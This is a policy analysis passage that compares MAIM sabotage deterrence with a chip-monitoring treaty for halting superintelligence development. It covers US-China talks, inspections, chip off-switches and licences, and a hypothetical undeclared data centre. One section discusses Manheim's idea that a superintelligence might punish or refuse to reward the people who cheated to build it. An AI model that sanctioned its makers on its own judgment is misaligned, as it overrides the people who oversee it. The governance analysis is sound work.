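The dialogue commits the two countries to talk, and the channel gives them a way to warn each other. War on the Rocks points out that neither one restrains AI development or includes verification or enforcement, and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps meant to prevent misunderstandings. The dialogue and channel resemble the secure lines in the second stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues. But that plan has both countries tracking their own chips from the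 first stage, while the agreement doesn't require either country to count its chips or admit inspectors.

The two governments had promised to hold the next exchange by November. In a speech that month, Bessent said he expected to discuss ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the governments were still setting up the incident channel. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

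Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The reported agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden about decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Even if both governments keep to the agreement, they could train models of any size, because it concerns who approves a military operation.

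On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These rules involve tracking where chips go, as a treaty would, but they are meant to keep the United States ahead. They may also make a treaty harder to verify later. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If China succeeded, inspectors could no longer track most of the world's AI chips through a few suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

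### Where each government stands on slowing down

Trump has refused to slow AI development. He told the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), his adviser David Sacks said in September that China had already rejected slowing down and that the United States could not verify any promise China made. Hendrycks and colleagues made much the same argument against a moratorium, but Sacks applied it to inspections that neither government has yet tried.

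After meeting Xi, however, Trump told Fox News that they both wanted AI safety regulations and would work together on reasonable rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. He may accept modest safety rules but reject anything that would hold American companies back, as a ban on large training runs certainly would.

China is publicly more supportive of international rules but no closer to accepting chip monitoring. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He did not offer to limit training or open data centres. China's preference for the UN also fits poorly with the treaty by Scher and colleagues,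 which would give the United States and China control over an agreement meant to bind everyone.

### The calls to slow down from inside the industry

Some AI developers were asking for more than their governments would offer. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to allowing the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators inside a company might see more of its work than chip inspectors would, but they don't answer to a foreign government, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement.

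Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. According to VOA, he urged researchers to leave the "default path", but this appeal does not commit Meta to anything. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

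An American slowdown might not need China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be thirteen or fourteen behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They learn from American models' outputs, from published and stolen ideas, and from seeing which methods succeed. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to learn from, so the United States would lose less of its lead than the usual argument assumes. This supports limited American regulation more than a long halt, during which Chinese developers could eventually catch up and keep going.

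A lasting halt would need China's agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets the same training limits for both countries, but American companies could keep using the models they had already trained, and the United States would start with more of the best chips. Chinese leaders might therefore see equal limits as a way to make the American lead permanent, unless the agreement also gave China a share of the computing power or access to the better models.

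## Whether the two approaches can be combined

Governments might do better by combining the two approaches than by relying on either alone. States that rely on sabotage have trouble telling a dangerous AI project from a harmless one, and treaty inspections would give them better information. A treaty is hard to enforce against a great power, and the threat of sabotage would give that power some reason to comply.

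### What each proposal takes from the other

Hendrycks and colleagues say four practices would make MAIM more stable: spying, inspections, sabotage and joint off-switches. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a counterpart to each.

| | MAIM | Chip treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out alone | Espionage | American and Chinese intelligence work, which other members promise not to obstruct |
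| Finding out together | Inspections, perhaps by an AI | Chip registers, monitoring inside data centres, short-notice inspections |
| Disabling alone | Sabotage, up to missile strikes | "Protective Actions" by any member |
| Disabling together | Joint off-switches | Orders to give up hardware, and perhaps remote deactivation |

The MAIM proposal is mostly about what a state can do alone, and the treaty proposal is mostly about what states can do together. The measures strengthen each other, because rivals have to find a project before they can stop it. Suppose that spies would find half of all secret projects and that saboteurs could stop 60% of the ones they knew about. Rivals would then stop 30% of projects, and even perfect sabotage would only raise this to 50%. If inspections helped them find 90% of projects, they would stop 54%. If off-switches also let them stop 90% of the projects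 they found, they would stop 81%. In the earlier model of deterrence, a government that stood to lose as much from failure as it would gain from success would race if rivals could stop 30% of projects, but hold back if they could stop 54%.

Scher and colleagues rely on deterrence more than their emphasis on inspection suggests. They want chips kept in known facilities partly because other countries could disable them more easily there, and they call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

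### Disputes and force under the treaty

Article XI of the treaty lets any member complain about another, which then has five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the complainant, the complainant can take the dispute to the Executive Council. The council can hold closed technical sessions, ask the treaty's technical body for more evidence, or order a short-notice inspection. If it finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members use force.

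This could work well against most countries. But the draft doesn't suspend the American or Chinese veto when that country is the one accused, so either could block a finding against itself.

Article XII avoids this deadlock by letting members act without a vote. This provides what Baruch wanted, penalties that no veto could block. Any member may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The target can be a government or a private group, inside or outside the treaty. The permitted actions include sabotaging the project with cyberattacks, seizing chips, and destroying AI hardware by military force.

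The attacks must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members are supposed to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. Article XII doesn't list the complaints procedure among these measures. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines, hoping that members will wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement could restrain a state that thought its security was at stake.

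A state that attacks must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or to treat the attack as aggression. If states believed this promise, the threat of sabotage would be more credible, because a saboteur would have less to fear. But it would also have less reason to wait for good evidence before attacking.

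Nobody has to approve that evidence beforehand. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalise a state that acted without good cause. This safeguard is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries most able to misuse the article, because either could presumably block a finding against itself.

A similar clause in the 1960 treaty on Cyprus has a discouraging history. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence and constitution. If they couldn't agree on joint action, each could act alone, but only to restore the arrangements the treaty had set up. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and its troops are still in the north of the island.

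Article XII would only partly ease MAIM's legal problem. A country that joined would consent in advance to attacks on its own forbidden projects, though lawyers could dispute whether that consent was valid. Countries that stayed out would not have consented, and the draft claims that self-defence may justify attacking them before they build a superintelligence. Most governments would probably reject that claim under present law.

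### How joint off-switches might work

Engineers could build a joint off-switch as either a kill switch or a licence. With a kill switch, a foreign government could permanently shut down the chips by sending a command, which the owner could try to block by cutting the building's outside connections. With a licence, the chips would work only while they kept receiving fresh digital permission from each government involved. Cutting the connections would stop these chips too, so the owner would have to forge the permission or alter the hardware to keep them running. Scher and colleagues mention both designs as ways to make leaving the treaty harder, but their draft requires neither.

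Governments would have to decide how long each licence lasted. If it lasted thirty days, a country that broke the treaty just after a renewal could run 100,000 H100s for a month. At the speeds assumed in the treaty proposal, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 260 times the limit on a training run. A one-day licence would cut this to about nine times the limit, but a technical fault or diplomatic quarrel lasting two days would then shut down every AI service that depended on the chips.

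Off-switches could also give each government a reason to use them first. If the United States and China could each disable the other's chips, whichever acted first would have the only working AI industry of any size. One remedy would be to link the switches, so that a government that disabled its rival's chips also disabled its own. A government could still halt a dangerous project this way, but it couldn't use the halt to get ahead. It might keep some unlinked chips in reserve, so inspectors would have to find those first.

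Joint off-switches will not be ready soon. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that security features that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be available within months. They think fitting the finished technology to existing chips could take another year or two, if governments were already tracking the chips. The switches are therefore more likely to strengthen an existing agreement than to help start one.

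### Three ways to combine threats and a treaty

Hendrycks and Khoja would start with deterrence. They doubt that governments will hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and they think the threat of sabotage would provide one. A state that could prove its data centres were harmless would have less to fear from its rivals. Over time, inspections would replace some spying, and governments could base enforceable agreements on the practices they had developed.

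The threat of sabotage puts more pressure on a government to accept inspections when its rivals are more likely to attack a harmless site. Suppose an innocent government sees a 20% chance of a mistaken attack that would do it 100 units of harm, and inspections would cut that chance to 5%. Inspections would then reduce its expected harm by 15, so it would accept them if exposing its secrets did 10 units of harm, but not if it did 30. If its rival were more careful and inspections cut the chance only from 5% to 1%, they would reduce expected harm by just 4, and the government would refuse in both cases. This creates a difficulty for MAIM because deterrence also requires states to promise to leave harmless projects alone, and the better they keep that promise, the less pressure an innocent government feels to accept inspections.

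MIRI would start with the treaty and keep sabotage for those who defied it. Before members used force, the accused country would normally have a chance to explain itself, and there would be a written rule to judge it by. The weakness is that the plan restrains no one until the treaty exists.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher had already compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, including an internationally coordinated halt and a regime in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. They preferred the halt and judged that the other three, including the sabotage regime, carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. But they thought countries could first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to restrict dangerous AI, and decide later whether to use it. Much of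 this work would also help MAIM, since a government that knows where the chips are can threaten a dangerous project more precisely.

A third option is to pursue both at once and fall back on deterrence if the treaty fails. *Against racing to AGI*, which predicts that deterrence would be temporary, recommends international cooperation as the main alternative to a race and carefully designed deterrence as a possible addition. Governments would negotiate limits while telling each other which projects they would sabotage in the meantime. If the treaty collapsed, each side would still know what the other would not tolerate. A country thinking of leaving the treaty would also not expect to build superintelligence unopposed.

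However, knowledge from inspections goes out of date, so a state that wanted the ability to disable its rival's data centres as a fallback would have to keep looking for weaknesses in them throughout the treaty's life. Its rival might discover this and conclude that the state was preparing to break the agreement. Deterrence would also begin under poor conditions, because the treaty would probably have collapsed over an accusation of cheating.

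Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that the superintelligence itself could act as an enforcer, a possibility the other plans leave out. Countries and companies would publicly agree on the principle that anyone who breaks an accepted agreement on AI should lose more than they gain by it. A superintelligence that shared human values would probably learn of this principle from its training data. It might then punish the people who had cheated to create it, or refuse to reward them. If it didn't share human values, its makers would have been foolish to build it at all.

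In the deterrence model, this would make winning less attractive. Suppose success is normally worth 100 to a government, but the government sees a 30% chance that its superintelligence would punish it, for a loss of 100. Success is then worth 40 on average. If a failed bid means a loss of 10, the chance of sabotage needed to deter the government falls from about 91% to 80%. The idea is most useful where inspectors and spies are weakest, because even a project that nobody detected couldn't be hidden from the AI it produced.

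An obvious gap in Manheim's proposal is an AI that simply obeys its makers. He accepts that such an AI is possible but thinks it would be untrustworthy enough to harm its makers' own interests. A government seeking dominance would probably want obedience above all, and could try to train out any concern for broken promises. Manheim claims only that his proposal would shift incentives "at least marginally" and reinforce other agreements, which seems about right.

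### An undeclared data centre

A hypothetical case shows how the two regimes would differ. Chinese satellites photograph a new windowless complex in the Nevada desert that the United States has not disclosed. From its substation and cooling equipment, analysts estimate that it draws 42 megawatts, enough for about 30,000 H100s. The building might hold ordinary military computers or AI chips that could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten hours and a hundred times that limit in about 39 days.

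Under MAIM alone, no rule prohibits the building. China has to find out what is happening inside, and its sources in American AI companies may know nothing about a secret government project. Beijing could ask Washington, perhaps through the AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026, but Washington would have no duty to answer. If China decided that the site was dangerous, it could interfere covertly or escalate. Russia could do the same without consulting China, and the United States might then blame the wrong country. An attack could look like the start of a war if the site turned out to be a military headquarters. But China might spend the critical months trying to confirm the site's purpose while an intelligence recursion was under way inside.

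Now suppose both countries belong to a treaty like MIRI's but without Article XII. China no longer has to guess what the site is for, since any undeclared cluster above the 16-chip threshold is a violation. It files a complaint, and the United States replies on the fifth day that the building holds ordinary servers. China asks for an inspection. If the United States consents in the council, it must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, foreign officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles as they leave, though someone could still send out a copy of a model by cable. Inspectors approved by both governments could soon tell whether the building held AI chips but would need longer to work out what the chips had been used for.

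Even if the council approved the inspection immediately, about six days would pass between the complaint and the inspectors' arrival. In that time, 30,000 H100s could do about fifteen times as much training as the treaty allows in a single run. The procedure is fast enough to interrupt a project that needs months, but it can't prevent someone from training a forbidden model.

The treaty fails more seriously if the United States blocks the inspection. China could impose sanctions, which would hurt its own economy too, or it could leave the treaty. But leaving lawfully would mean giving up its large clusters in response to American cheating, so China would be more likely to ignore the withdrawal rules and start racing.

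In a combined regime, China would follow the same steps, but backed by Article XII. A refusal to admit inspectors would also be evidence that the site is forbidden. Suppose China begins with a 30% suspicion that it is, and expects innocent governments to admit inspectors 80% of the time and guilty ones 10%. A US refusal would raise its suspicion to about 66%. If China instead expected innocent governments to admit inspectors only half the time, because they often had military secrets to protect, a refusal would raise its suspicion to only about 44%. The treaty would therefore work better if it gave governments a way to show inspectors that a secret building contained no AI chips without revealing what it did contain.

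China could then try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If those failed, it could disable the site's cooling with a cyberattack and publish its reasons. Joint off-switches probably wouldn't help, since a government hiding a data centre would fill it with chips that didn't have them. The United States would have promised in the treaty not to retaliate, but a president who believed the site didn't violate the treaty might well break that promise.

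The combination handles this case best, mainly because a question, a deadline and an offer of inspection would come before any attack. Unlike MAIM alone, it gives an innocent government an easy way to avoid attack. It also gives a guilty government something to fear, which a treaty without force does not. But if a guilty great power refused to back down, China would still have to choose, as under MAIM, between attacking a nuclear-armed rival and letting the project continue.

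### Where the two approaches conflict

The list of data centres that the treaty would give inspectors would also be a list of targets for sabotage. Each country would have to register the location of every large cluster, the number and type of its chips, and how they connect. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Satellites already show where the largest sites are, so the greater danger is that inspectors would learn things useful for attacking something else, such as the power grid or a military network that shared the building.

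Governments could reduce this risk. The treaty already calls for members to keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible, which would make both inspections and attacks more precise. Automated inspectors would reveal even less, if anyone could build ones that both sides trusted. But a treaty that relies on Protective Actions can't keep all such information from potential attackers, who would need some of it to carry out the threat.

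Scher and colleagues cite the inspections in Iraq during the 1990s as a precedent for Protective Actions. When Iraq obstructed UN inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. The attack ended inspections for almost four years, because the inspectors had left just before it and Iraq didn't let inspectors back in until November 2002. If members of a chip treaty attacked a country for obstructing inspections, they could likewise lose access to its data centres just when they most needed it.

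Sabotage can also disrupt negotiations. The explosion at Iran's Natanz plant in April 2021 came five days after talks opened in Vienna on reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran responded by enriching uranium to a higher level, though the talks continued. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and Iran cancelled the meeting.

Rivals could promise to suspend sabotage, but not spying, while they negotiated. The promise would be hard to check, because a failed training run may be an accident or an attack. MAIM also relies on covert sabotage as one of its milder options, whereas the treaty requires an attacker to explain itself publicly "as soon as security permits". Governments that wanted both approaches would have to give up most secret sabotage once the treaty took effect, but members could then treat any covert attack as a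 violation.

Gathering chips into fewer places makes them easier to inspect and attack, but also easier for the host government to seize. If a government expelled the inspectors, its country's computing power would already be assembled, and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of it. Suppose a country had a million H100s split evenly among twenty data centres and its rivals destroyed eighteen. The remaining 100,000 chips could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit, in about twelve days. Linked off-switches would work better than missiles because they could disable every declared chip at once, but they will take years to develop.

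The disagreement about where to put data centres is much easier to settle. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities so that an attack would harm fewer people. Scher and colleagues leave this requirement out of their draft because many data centres are already near cities and because other countries could probably shut them down without much harm to bystanders. A combined agreement could leave existing sites alone and require new ones to be built far from cities.

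Both strategies lead to an attempt at superintelligence that several countries supervise, although MAIM gets there through a temporary standoff and the treaty through a halt that may last for decades. Both would also let a worried great power delay the attempt. That power could threaten sabotage under MAIM. The treaty's members would hold a review every three years, and either the United States or China could refuse to loosen the limits.

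The two approaches are much harder to reconcile on what AI companies may do in the meantime. MAIM would let them keep improving their models as long as they avoided a recursion, while the treaty would forbid them to train anything as large as GPT-4. Governments could compromise by freezing training at the current frontier and banning recursion. But inspectors would still have to do their hardest job, checking that nobody is using the permitted models for forbidden research.

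If states start with deterrence and negotiate a treaty several years later, the treaty will be harder to police. Governments could avoid some of this difficulty by starting to locate chips and test inspection methods now, whichever approach they favour. They would still have to choose between stopping large training runs before trying the threat of sabotage and letting AI become harder to control while they find out whether the threat works.
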